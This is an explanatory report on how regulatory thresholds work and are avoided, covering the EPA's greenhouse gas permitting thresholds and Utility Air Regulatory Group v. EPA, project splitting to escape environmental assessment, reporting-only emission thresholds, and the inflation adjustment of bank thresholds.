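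These were tons of "carbon dioxide equivalent", a unit that weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. Under the rule, a ton of methane counted as 21 tons and a ton of sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas, as 23,900. A plant that leaked five tons of sulphur hexafluoride would therefore exceed 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The act's own thresholds are in ordinary tons, so to stay within the act, the EPA required a plant to exceed both the new threshold and the old threshold by weight.

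The EPA chose the levels by estimating how much work the permitting agencies could manage. It proposed 25,000 tons in 2009, then settled on 100,000 after state and local agencies objected that it had underestimated their workload. It promised not to go below 50,000 before April 2016, and said it might later exempt some small sources permanently.

| Threshold for greenhouse gases | Major sources | Agencies' yearly cost | Share of stationary sources' greenhouse gases covered |
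|---|---|---|---|
| None of its own (only plants already major for another pollutant) | 15,000 | $78 million | 65% |
| 100,000 tons (75,000 for modifications) | 15,550 | $105 million | 67% |
| 50,000 tons | 18,500 | $147 million | 70% |
| 25,000 tons | 22,500 | $355 million | 75% |
| 100 or 250 tons, as in the act | 6.1 million | $22.5 billion | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from 25,000 tons to the numbers in the act would have added about $22 billion a year in costs and raised coverage by only three percentage points. Emissions would have fallen by even less, because an existing building's operating permit would usually have set no limit on its greenhouse gases.

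The 100,000-ton threshold added only 550 plants, partly because many plants of that size were already major sources because of their other emissions. By the emission factors, a modern gas boiler large enough to emit 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide would also emit roughly 80 to 160 tons of nitrogen oxides, depending on its burners.

### Absurd results and administrative necessity

The EPA needed a legal reason to replace a threshold that Congress had written into law. It mainly argued that courts do not apply a law literally when the result would be absurd, meaning plainly contrary to what the legislature wanted. Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate in 1977 that its bill left out houses, farms, schools and grocery stores. Congress also wanted the programme to allow economic growth in places with clean air, but a ten-year queue for permits would have stopped construction there.

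The EPA also relied on administrative necessity, a doctrine that lets an agency adjust a duty it cannot carry out. The agency must first simplify the work as far as the law allows and show that the rest is still impossible. It may then depart from the law only as far as necessary. The EPA defended its gradual schedule with a third argument, that agencies may tackle a large problem one step at a time.

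There is strong evidence that Congress never meant to regulate school boilers, but it doesn't show which part of the law should not be read literally. The EPA listed four possible terms, including the source, the tonnage and the pollutant. It thought the choice among them had no legal effect, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

### Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA

Industry groups and several states challenged the rule. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, decided in June 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion.

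Scalia started with the words "any air pollutant". In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court had read the act's general definition of a pollutant broadly, but the EPA had often given the term a narrower meaning in particular programmes. Congress had designed these permits for a small number of large plants that could afford them. Counting greenhouse gases would extend the permits to millions of sources and greatly expand the EPA's power without clear permission from Congress. Scalia therefore concluded that the EPA's reading was unreasonable.

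The EPA could not change the thresholds to make its reading of the law workable, because the statute sets them unambiguously at 100 and 250 tons. Scalia wrote that an agency may not "revise clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice". The EPA's own evidence that the thresholds did not work for greenhouse gases also strengthened the case that Congress had not meant greenhouse gases to trigger the permits.

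The Court upheld the other half of the programme by seven votes to two. A plant that needs a construction permit anyway because of a conventional pollutant can also be required to control its greenhouse gases. That duty covers "each pollutant subject to regulation" under the act, and applying it to greenhouse gases brings no new plants into the programme.

The act also sets no tonnage at which this duty begins, and the Court accepted that the EPA may exempt trivial amounts. The EPA can therefore choose a number, but it has to justify its choice. It had admitted that its 75,000-ton figure did not represent a trivial amount, and that the right cutoff for trivial amounts might be much lower.

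Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by three colleagues, agreed that the act could not apply literally, but he would have read an exception for small emitters into "any source" rather than one for greenhouse gases into "any air pollutant". Brookings' *The Supreme Court Rules on EPA Regulations* reports Breyer's objection that the majority was rewriting the act just as much as the EPA had. Scalia answered that he would "shudder to contemplate" what a power to add unwritten exceptions would do to democratic government.

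Breyer's reading fits the purpose of the act better, since it covers the large plants and exempts the school boilers. But it requires someone to decide which sources count as small, and the act gives no guidance. The EPA itself had quadrupled its threshold between its proposal and its final rule. Scalia's reading avoids that question, but it exempts a plant that emits a million tons of carbon dioxide if the plant emits little else.

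Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have gone further than Scalia and not required even plants that needed a permit anyway to control greenhouse gases. Alito thought *Massachusetts v. EPA* was wrongly decided and that the control technology rule was unsuited to these gases.

The ruling exempted few large emitters. Plants that need permits anyway produce about 83% of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, and the sources that the Court excluded produce 3%, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA's Expansive Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. That 3% more likely comes from the few hundred extra plants above 100,000 tons than from the millions of schools, churches and shops to which the article attributes it. In the EPA's 2010 table, those plants account for 2% and all the smaller sources for another 11%.

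The outcome was mild largely because burning fuel produces carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides together, so the old thresholds still covered most of the large emitters. If the new pollutant had come mainly from plants that emitted nothing else, the same ruling would have left most of it outside the permit programmes.

### The position in December 2026

In August 2015, the EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Permitting for Greenhouse Gases* (2015) removed the thresholds the courts had struck down from the agency's regulations. The Supreme Court's decision still stands, but the EPA is now withdrawing the regulations that first brought greenhouse gases into the permit programmes.

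On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding for vehicles. A coalition of states that included Massachusetts and California challenged the rescission in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and health groups also argue that the agency did not follow proper procedures (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In April the appeals court declined to set a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton 2026), a blog post that strongly supports the repeal.

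In September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to remove the remaining greenhouse gas standards for them. States, cities and health groups have challenged the repeal (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*).

Both disputes matter for permits because the control technology duty covers only pollutants that are "subject to regulation" under the act. If the EPA withdrew every greenhouse gas standard and won in court, a new power plant that needed a permit for nitrogen oxides might no longer have to control its carbon dioxide. Any greenhouse gas standard that remained under another part of the act could keep the duty in place, and the 100- and 250-ton thresholds would stay the same either way.

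### Why nobody could simply convert the number

Congress chose the act's 100-ton threshold because, for the pollutants it knew, that amount usually indicated a large industrial plant. The threshold seemed to suit any pollutant, since a ton is the same weight of any gas, but it was useful only while 100 tons indicated a large plant. A change in what the law counted would have multiplied the number of major sources by 400 in a single day, whereas inflation takes decades to reduce the real value of a dollar threshold.

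The EPA had no neutral way to convert the 100-ton threshold into one for carbon dioxide. A small gas boiler emits 1,200 times as much carbon dioxide as nitrogen oxides, so 100 tons of nitrogen oxides corresponds to 120,000 tons of carbon dioxide. It emits almost 16,000 times as much carbon dioxide as particulate matter, which would put the threshold at about 1.6 million tons. The ratios differ for other fuels. To set a new threshold, the EPA therefore had to judge which plants were worth regulating and how much work the agencies could do.

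Congress could have made that judgement with a short amendment, but it never did. It could also have let the EPA set thresholds for new pollutants from the start. The act lets the EPA set a threshold below 10 tons for an especially potent hazardous pollutant, but it does not let the agency raise the 100- or 250-ton thresholds for a pollutant that plants emit in much larger amounts.

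## Can a project be split to avoid environmental assessment?

A Texas reviewer suspected project splitting at ITC's tank terminal in Houston. Splitting is also an old problem in environmental impact assessment. An assessment is a study of the harm that a road, mine or power station might do, and the developer has to complete it before building.

In the EU, the developer writes a report on the project's likely effects and the alternatives it considered. The public has at least 30 days to comment. The authority then reaches a reasoned conclusion, which it must take into account, but it may still approve a harmful project. An assessment therefore takes time and money and exposes the developer to objections, but doesn't in itself stop the project.

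### Two lists of projects

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) divides projects into two lists. Projects in Annex I always need an assessment, and many of its entries have a size threshold.

| Project | Assessment is mandatory for |
|---|---|
| Thermal power station | 300 megawatts (MW) of heat or more |
| New road with four or more lanes | 10 km or more |
| Airport | A runway of 2,100 m or more |
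| Quarry | More than 25 hectares |
| Pig farm | More than 3,000 production pigs |
| Dam | More than 10 million cubic metres of water |

Motorways and nuclear power stations are on this list whatever their size.

Annex II covers wind farms, shorter roads, smaller quarries, shopping centres and many other projects, without giving any sizes. Each member state decides which of them need an assessment by examining them case by case, setting thresholds, or both. A 2014 amendment explicitly allows a state to exempt projects below one threshold, require an assessment above a higher one, and examine those in between individually. But when a state sets thresholds, it must consider where projects are, what they do and how their effects add to those of other projects, as well as their size.

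### One wind farm presented as three

Suppose a country requires an assessment only for wind farms with ten or more turbines. A developer that wants 24 turbines on a ridge sets up three companies, and each applies for a farm of eight, so none of them needs an assessment.

Suppose also that each farm would kill four eagles a year, and that the local population could withstand losing ten a year. No single farm would endanger the eagles, but the three together would kill twelve. Even an honest study of one farm would miss the danger if it ignored the other two.

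Splitting a project is worse for the public than shrinking it. If a developer cut its plan from 24 turbines to nine, it would lose the income from the other 15, but those turbines would not be built on the ridge. If it split the plan instead, it would build all 24 and pay only for some extra paperwork.

### Ireland's size-only thresholds

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out its main objections to such thresholds in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction of 50 hectares or more, new forests of more than 70 hectares and land reclamation of 100 hectares or more. It exempted smaller projects regardless of location.

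The court's first objection was that size alone is not enough, because a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. For example, planting trees on an active blanket bog destroys the bog. The court suggested setting several thresholds, with lower ones for more sensitive places or more harmful kinds of project.

The second objection was that Ireland had not prevented splitting. Its forestry rule did aggregate a project with any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But different developers could plant next to each other without an assessment if each kept to 70 hectares. The Pettigo Plateau, a bog that conservationists valued highly, covers about 2,097 hectares, so 30 developers could in theory have planted all of it. A single developer could also have planted 70 hectares every three years, or 700 hectares in 30 years.

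Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court held that the Commission didn't have to, because the flaw was in the wording of the law and the directive aims to stop damage before it happens. Ireland also did not dispute that peat extraction projects had never been assessed, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry.

The Commission lost on one point because it had shown that sheep farming had grown without restraint, with the help of subsidies, but not that grazing more sheep was a "project". Activities can't be added together under an assessment law that doesn't cover them.

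A developer cannot safely rely on an unlawful threshold either. In *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (WLR Daily, 2013), a case about Salzburg's airport, the EU court held that if a state's threshold breaches the directive, its authorities must still examine whether the project is likely to have significant effects. The US Supreme Court held the EPA to the Clean Air Act's tonnages even though they produced absurd results. The EU court has more freedom with Annex II thresholds because member states set them within limits imposed by the directive.

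### A Spanish railway and a Madrid ring road

Both of the best-known Spanish cases involved public authorities. In *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 16 September 2004*, usually called *Commission v Spain*, the Court of Justice considered a second track on 13.2 km of railway, more than half of it on a new route around Benicasim. Annex I covers lines for "long-distance" traffic, and Spain argued that a link between two neighbouring towns was not long-distance.

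The section was part of a 251 km line from Valencia to Tarragona. The court pointed out that if Spain were right, a government could exempt any long railway by building it as a series of short ones. It also treated Spain's good faith as irrelevant. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than the American rule against avoiding merger notification, which depends on the parties' purpose.

The second case, *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), is closer to the wind farm example. Madrid's city council was rebuilding almost all of the M-30 ring road, partly underground. It split the work into 15 sub-projects, and only one involved more than 5 km of existing road, the length at which regional rules required an assessment.

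The council argued that the directive did not mention urban roads and that the work would benefit the environment. The court rejected both arguments. An assessment is how one finds out whether a project does more good than harm, and some estimates suggested that the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The court left it to the Spanish judge to decide whether the 15 parts belonged together, considering in particular how close and how similar they were and how they affected each other.

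The ruling came three and a half years after the council approved the work. By then the road was almost complete, according to *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, an article by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling. When a court enforces a rule against splitting projects only after construction, the rule can protect neighbourhoods facing later projects, but it is too late for the one that sued.

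### Segmentation in the United States

American lawyers call splitting a project "segmentation". The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has no general size threshold. It requires a federal agency to prepare a full impact statement before carrying out or permitting a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Segmentation can make the effects of each part look too insignificant to require a full statement.

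Regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality used to require agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger plan that justified them. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), a company had filed four separate applications to upgrade one gas pipeline. A federal appeals court applied the rule and held that the regulator should have studied the four upgrades together.

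The council withdrew its regulations in April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, so agencies now rely on their own procedures. Between those dates, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A regulator had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The court held that the regulator did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because these would be separate projects. It also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far a study should extend.

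The ruling probably makes segmentation harder to challenge, because an agency that treats four pipelines as separate can now ask the court to defer to that choice. But the ruling doesn't say that an agency may split one pipeline into four. EU law, as written, is stricter because authorities must also consider how a project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects, whoever owns them.

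### How common is splitting?

Court cases show that projects are split to avoid environmental assessment, but there is little evidence of how often. In India, for example, the state of Haryana offered quarry leases of at most 4.5 hectares each when only mines of 5 hectares or more needed environmental clearance. In *Deepak Kumar v. State of Haryana* (2012), India's Supreme Court required clearance for smaller leases too.

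Exempt projects are also hard to study because they produce no assessments to count. The Commission told the court in the Irish case that it had trouble finding concrete evidence about projects below the thresholds.

British solar farms provide the best figures on how energy developers respond to a size threshold. Until the end of 2025, a solar farm in England above 50 MW counted as a nationally significant project and needed consent from central government, while developers of smaller farms applied to the local planning authority. IPE Real Assets counted 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects between 2010 and 2024 that had planning permission or were waiting for a decision. Only 12 were above 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW. Solar Energy UK, an industry body, reported that nobody had proposed a farm just above the threshold.

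A minister told the House of Lords in May 2025 that a large number of projects were "artificially capping their capacity at just below the 50-megawatt threshold" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). BCLP's *Proposed planning policy for wind and solar farms*, a law firm's briefing, also says that the cluster just under 50 MW is no coincidence. The usual explanation is that the national procedure costs too much for a project only slightly above the line. None of these sources gives the number of farms at each size, so we cannot calculate the excess below 50 MW from them.

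The solar figures are weak evidence on whether developers avoided environmental assessment, because the threshold decided who approved a farm, and a local authority could still require an assessment for a smaller one. The figures also don't show whether developers built smaller projects or split large ones. A developer with room for 100 MW might have built 49.9 MW and left half the site empty, or applied for two adjacent farms of 49.9 MW each. Checking which farms share an owner, a boundary or a grid connection would help to distinguish the two.

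Some solar farms below 50 MW may also have been bigger than their stated capacity suggested. An enquirer quoted in the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312* doubted that a farm with 205,656 panels, each 1.66 m by 1 m, could have a capacity of only 49 MW. If the panels were 18% efficient, they could produce about 61 MW in full sun. But the inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, may have limited the farm to 49 MW. The government has since clarified that the threshold applies to the inverters' combined capacity, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers can therefore cover more land with panels without crossing the threshold, even though neighbours mostly notice how much land a farm covers.

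Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026) reports that the threshold in England rose to 100 MW on 31 December 2025. If the old threshold caused the gap, farms of 50 to 100 MW should now appear, and a new cluster should form just below 100 MW. The Cleveland Fed found the same kind of evidence when bank thresholds moved.

### What should count as one project?

An anti-splitting rule can use four tests, and each has a gap.

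| Test | Splitting it catches | Splitting it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | One developer files several applications | Developers use separate companies or partners |
| Proximity | Parts stand side by side | Parts stand just beyond the set distance |
| Timing | Phases follow each other quickly | The developer waits between phases |
| Functional link | Parts need each other or share equipment | Each part could operate alone |

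Ireland's forestry rule required the first three conditions at once, so a developer could escape it by failing any one of them. The single-source test for air permits has the same weakness because it also requires every condition to hold. The Madrid test is harder to escape because a judge weighs several factors together, but a developer cannot work out the result in advance.

The functional link is probably the most useful test for wind and solar farms, because it is expensive to hide. Three wind farms on one ridge would normally share an access road and a substation. To look independent, each would need its own, which could easily cost more than an assessment. For roads and railways, it is sensible to ask whether anyone would build one section without the others. A bypass might pass, but a tunnel that ends in the middle of a ring road would not.

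Common ownership works best as a test for project splitting when the rule covers whoever controls or finances the named companies. It is much less useful when a project changes hands between phases. Merger law has similar difficulty with investors who buy many small firms one at a time.

### Growing in stages

A developer can also start small and expand. At Clonfinane Bog in Ireland, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, without an assessment. By 1996, when somebody asked whether it needed one, the extraction covered more than 50 hectares.

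EU law currently allows authorities to require an assessment for any extension that may do significant harm. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that authorities screen extensions but require a full assessment only for "major works" whose environmental risks are similar to or greater than those of the original project. *The EU's proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns that this seems to raise the threshold for a full assessment considerably and needs clarifying.

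If the test is read literally, a developer could avoid a full assessment by expanding in stages. Suppose a plant starts with 100 units of environmental risk and adds 60 units in each of four extensions. No extension comes close to the original 100, so none would need a full assessment, but the plant would end up with 340. Comparing the total growth since the last assessment with the original project would prevent this, because the second extension would bring the growth to 120, more than the original 100.

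The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their position in September 2026, and the Irish presidency wants a deal by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* reports that Parliament adopted its own position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268 and must still negotiate the final text.

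### When nobody has split anything

The hardest case is when unrelated people each do something small. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland, a survey found 59 sites where people had recently cleared land for pasture, often by levelling the rock with bulldozers. The sites covered 256 hectares, an average of about 4 hectares each, and none had an environmental assessment.

Lowering the threshold would not have solved this. Even a 10-hectare threshold, a tenth of Ireland's, would have missed at least 34 of the sites, because at most 25 could have been that large. An aggregation rule would not have worked either, unless it treated every landowner in the Burren as one developer. Thirty-one of the sites were in places proposed for protection as natural heritage, so Ireland's argument that clearing 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of 30,000 was weaker than it would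 have been for ordinary land.

Considering cumulative effects helps, but it puts more of the burden on later applicants. In the wind farm example, suppose three unrelated developers apply in turn. The first two farms would together kill eight eagles a year, which the population can bear, so the authority approves them. The third would raise the total to twelve and might need an expensive study or a redesign, although it would do no more harm than either of the others. Developers would then have a reason to apply before they have planned carefully.

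An authority can avoid this by first studying the whole area and deciding how much development it can take. EU law already requires a similar assessment for some public plans, but farmers who clear their own fields are not following such a plan. For them, the court's suggestion to vary thresholds by location is more practical. Ireland could have required permission to level any limestone pavement in the Burren and kept the 100-hectare threshold for ordinary farmland.

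## What does a threshold that triggers only reporting achieve?

A firm above a reporting-only threshold has to disclose information, but it does not have to change anything it does or wait for an answer. Under merger notification, a firm does have to wait for an answer, and a developer who needs an environmental assessment must finish it before building.

The United States has two large pollution programmes with thresholds that trigger only reporting. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers most plants that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The Toxics Release Inventory covers plants that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical.

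### What plants file, and who checks it

In a 2008 spending act, Congress told the EPA to require reports of greenhouse gas emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy" (EPA, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025). The agency generally set the threshold at 25,000 tons, which *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) equates to the emissions from a year's energy use in 2,200 homes.

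The threshold counts what a plant actually emits, so an ordinary school boiler falls far below it. In 2010 the programme covered about 6,200 facilities, which produced roughly half of all US emissions. The EPA expected the Clean Air Act's own thresholds to require permits for 6.1 million facilities, about a thousand times as many. About 8,200 facilities, fuel suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites now report.

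A plant reports its emissions of each gas separately, and often does so for each boiler or furnace, along with the unit's type, maximum power and fuel. The simplest way to calculate emissions is to multiply the fuel burned by a standard factor. Larger units need more exact methods, and the strictest requires instruments that measure emissions continuously, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000.

Nobody outside the company has to verify the report. The EPA's software checks it for likely errors, and the agency's staff can question anything odd. A false or missing report could cost a company up to $37,500 a day, but Tomar writes that, as of January 2023, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the programme.

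The totals also depend on the calculation method. In 2024 the EPA revised its methods for oil and gas companies to fill gaps in their reports. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes one industry consultant who expected reported methane to rise by about 16% and another who expected it to rise four- to tenfold at some companies. If the second consultant is right, those companies' earlier reports left out at least three-quarters of their methane.

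### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India. It applies to plants in listed industries with at least ten full-time employees. A plant must report on a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Thresholds are much lower for chemicals that build up in living things, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The plant reports how much it released into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures.

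Because the threshold counts the amount handled rather than the amount released, small changes near the threshold can distort the reported totals. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and half of it evaporates. If the factory cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its actual releases fall by 6%, from 5,250 pounds to 4,950. But it no longer has to report, so its releases in the inventory fall to zero.

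Tomar cites research that attributes a dramatic decline in toxic emissions to the inventory, and describes how journalists and environmentalists focused on the worst performers. Such publicity probably works best for toxic pollution, which harms people who live nearby and know whom to blame. It is hard to say how much of the decline publicity caused, because the EPA started publishing at almost the same time as plants started reporting, and there is no earlier national record for comparison.

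### Does publishing emissions reduce them?

The greenhouse gas programme allows a better test. Plants began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the data until January 2012. Tomar compared American plants from 2010 to 2013 with Canadian plants in the same industries, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. He excluded power plants, municipal waste sites and all plants in California.

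After publication, emissions from the American plants fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Measurement without publication seems to have had no effect. Tomar estimated the plants' carbon dioxide emissions for 2008 and 2009 and found no significant change when private reporting to the EPA began.

Tomar argues that managers used the data to compare their plants with competitors' plants. Differences in emissions within each industry shrank by 20% to 31%, and plants that emitted more carbon than their peers for the same output made larger cuts. A plant's rank among its peers predicts its later cuts when Tomar calculates it from figures that were public at the time, but not when he uses newer figures that managers could not yet have seen. Emissions also fell more in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests that managers were thinking about future laws.

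Cheap shale gas could also explain the cuts, because a plant emits less when it switches to gas from oil or coal. Tomar adjusts for regional gas prices, but the adjustment may not remove the whole effect. The study also finds that after disclosure, American firms' capital spending rose by 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian firms. For a firm with $10 billion in assets, that is an extra $250 million a year, which seems far too much to be a response to published emissions data. Something else probably raised American investment in those years, and it may have affected emissions too. But neither gas prices nor an investment boom readily explains why only the published figures predict the cuts.

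Disclosure also appears to have reduced emissions in Britain. In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies of any size to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms. A 2020 draft by Downar and colleagues had put the cut at 14% to 18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimates about 16% for the same rule. All these estimates show a cut, but its size clearly depends on how researchers measure it. Tomar adds that the British companies' emissions data were already available elsewhere, so these studies measure only the effect of making the data more prominent.

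### Do plants stay below the reporting line?

There is little direct evidence on whether plants hold their emissions just below 25,000 tons to avoid reporting. Tomar found that plants that eventually left the programme had reduced emissions by 33.2%. A plant with 26,000 tons needs to cut only 4% to get below the threshold, so a fall of a third looks more like a result of shrinking production than an attempt to avoid reporting.

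The programme's exit rule also makes avoidance less attractive. A plant that has started reporting must normally stay below 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three, before it can stop. The rule does not deter avoidance by a new plant, which could be designed to stay under the threshold from the start.

A facility can fall below a reporting threshold without emitting any less if the regulator changes what counts toward it. Some oil and gas facilities now count emissions from the fuel they burn as well as the gas they leak or vent. In 2025 the EPA proposed that they stop counting the fuel emissions. The agency expects that 67% of those now above the 25,000-ton threshold would then fall below it.

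### The same number with a price attached

Some governments charge for emissions above a similar cutoff. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) lists annual cutoffs from 2,500 tons in the UK to 100,000 in Alberta and Mexico. California and Quebec use 25,000 tons for their carbon markets, which began in 2013.

In Oumarou's model, the cutoff is a notch, because a plant above it pays for every ton it emits, including the first 25,000. Californian permits rose from about $10 to $22 a ton during the study period, so crossing the cutoff would cost a plant $250,000 at the lower price and $550,000 at the higher, less the value of any free permits. By comparison, the federal reporting programme costs $303 million a year, or about $37,000 per reporter. If avoidance grows with the burden, it should be much easier to find in California.

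Californian facilities clustered below 25,000 tons in 2013, but not in 2011. The cluster disappears when Oumarou looks only at facilities that were already in the data in 2011. Oumarou concludes that existing plants found it too expensive to change their equipment, while new ones chose cleaner technology to stay below the threshold.

The new facilities in the data may instead have been old plants that had only just begun to report. The share of facilities below the cutoff rose by more than ten percentage points between 2011 and 2012, a large change for newly built plants to cause in one year. If California had begun to collect reports from smaller emitters, the same jump would appear without any avoidance.

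The formal tests are also inconclusive. Oumarou lists significant breaks at the cutoff in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but not in 2013, when the graph shows the cluster. Among facilities present since 2011, the break is significant only in 2017 and 2021. These later dates would fit a response to rising permit prices, but two significant results in so many years are weak evidence. A stronger test would compare plants near 25,000 tons in California with similar plants in states where those above the cutoff only have to report.

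Any avoidance in California probably has little effect on total emissions. On average, 40% of the facilities in the data are below the cutoff, but they produce only about 1% of the emissions. Using a model in which plants deliberately cluster below the cutoff, Oumarou estimates that ending the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2%.

The United States nearly created a better experiment by adding a payment to an existing reporting threshold. In 2022 Congress imposed a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases. But in March 2025 Congress overturned the EPA's rule for collecting the charge, according to the agency's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, and that July Congress postponed the charge to 2034.

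### The plan to end the programme

In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending greenhouse gas reporting for 46 source categories. The proposal would also suspend reporting by most oil and gas facilities until 2034, when the methane charge is due to begin.

The proposal was still not final in early December 2026, and the EPA has repeatedly postponed the reports for 2025. They were originally due on 31 March 2026, but *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline to 30 October. The agency expected to finish the repeal by then, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). On 8 October it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, while it considers comments on the proposal (EPA, 2026). The duty to report still exists, but the data are already eight months past their original due date.

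The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act lets it collect information only for particular purposes, such as writing emission standards or finding violations. It has no plans to write standards for most of the industries that report. It also argues that the 2008 spending act required it to write a reporting rule but not to keep one forever. Critics can answer that the Clean Air Act explicitly allows the agency to collect information on a "continuous basis". The EPA acknowledges this wording and concedes that its new reading differs from its earlier one. Its fallback argument is that the power is optional and that it no longer considers the information necessary.

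The agency says it can send targeted requests to particular industries if it needs data later. It also points to a federal survey of manufacturers' energy use. That survey takes place only every four years, covers a sample of manufacturers and omits some sources of emissions. The survey data could help estimate a national total, but a manager could not use them to compare one cement works with another. The EPA also considered a voluntary programme but rejected it, partly because the reports might be incomplete and hard to verify.

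States could fill some of the gap. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes a New York rule, adopted in December 2025, that will produce its first reports in June 2027. California, Colorado, Oregon and Washington have also protected their programmes against changes in the federal rule. New Jersey, Maryland and Massachusetts refer to the federal rule without fixing a version, so its repeal could leave gaps in their rules. Even Colorado has had to accept late reports because the EPA's reporting software is out of date. State figures may be hard to combine because New York measures each gas's warming effect over 20 years, while California and the EPA use 100 years, which gives methane much less weight.

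### Is reporting a good place to start?

Reporting costs less than most regulation, and it can give officials data before they choose a threshold for stricter rules. But the EPA set its 100,000-ton permit threshold for greenhouse gases in June 2010, more than a year before the first reports arrived, so it had to rely on estimates. It did use the reports to help write standards for oil and gas facilities and landfills in 2016, and for power plants in 2024.

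Most of the data never led to a standard, as the EPA now objects, but the agency itself decides whether to write standards, and in September it repealed most of the power plant rules (EPA, 2026). The $303 million total also makes the cost argument look stronger than it is, because $256 million of it comes from oil and gas reporting. Reporting by the 46 categories that the EPA wants to drop permanently costs only about $47 million a year.

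If disclosure reduces emissions, the programme has been useful even without new standards. A plant that emits 100,000 tons a year would avoid 7,900 tons if it cut emissions by 7.9%, Tomar's estimate. At the average reporting cost of $37,000, that is less than $5 per ton avoided, though the plant may also have to pay for new equipment. The programme's value depends largely on whether Tomar's estimate is right and whether plants would keep their emissions down after publication stopped.

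Weak verification matters more when the data are later used for other purposes. A plant's operator has little reason to falsify a report that nobody acts on, but a strong reason if a payment comes to depend on the same figure. California therefore requires verification of the reports behind its carbon market. A government that plans to attach duties to a reported number would do well to test its verification while little money is at stake.

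A reporting requirement can also lead businesses to defend it. Many businesses asked the EPA to keep at least part of the programme because they use the data to meet foreign legal requirements or to show customers that their products are relatively clean. But Santarsiero found that oil and gas companies publicly backed the programme while privately pressing the EPA to weaken the new methane methods.

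This support has not protected the programme from delay, and the programme's legal basis may matter more. The EPA created most of the reporting duties under a general power to request information, and now treats them as optional. But Congress wrote oil and gas reporting into the Clean Air Act when it created the methane charge, and the EPA accepts that this reporting must resume in 2034.

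## How should a threshold change over time?

An agency cannot easily drop a duty that Congress has written into a statute or update a dollar amount set there, even when inflation and growth have changed what the amount means.

### What $100 billion has become

Updating the Federal Reserve's 2019 thresholds in January 2026 would have raised them by 41.8%. That figure is based on nominal GDP, the value at current prices of everything the economy produces.

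The Community Reinvestment Act offers a convenient way to calculate the change in consumer prices, because its small-bank threshold follows them every year. That threshold was $1.305 billion in 2020 and is $1.649 billion in 2026. The two figures reflect prices up to November 2019 and November 2025, so the equivalents of $100 billion are

consumer prices: $100 billion × 1.649 / 1.305 ≈ $126 billion,

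nominal GDP: $100 billion × 1.418 ≈ $142 billion.

| Threshold set in 2019 | Adjusted for consumer prices | Adjusted for nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $126 billion | $142 billion |
| $250 billion | $316 billion | $355 billion |
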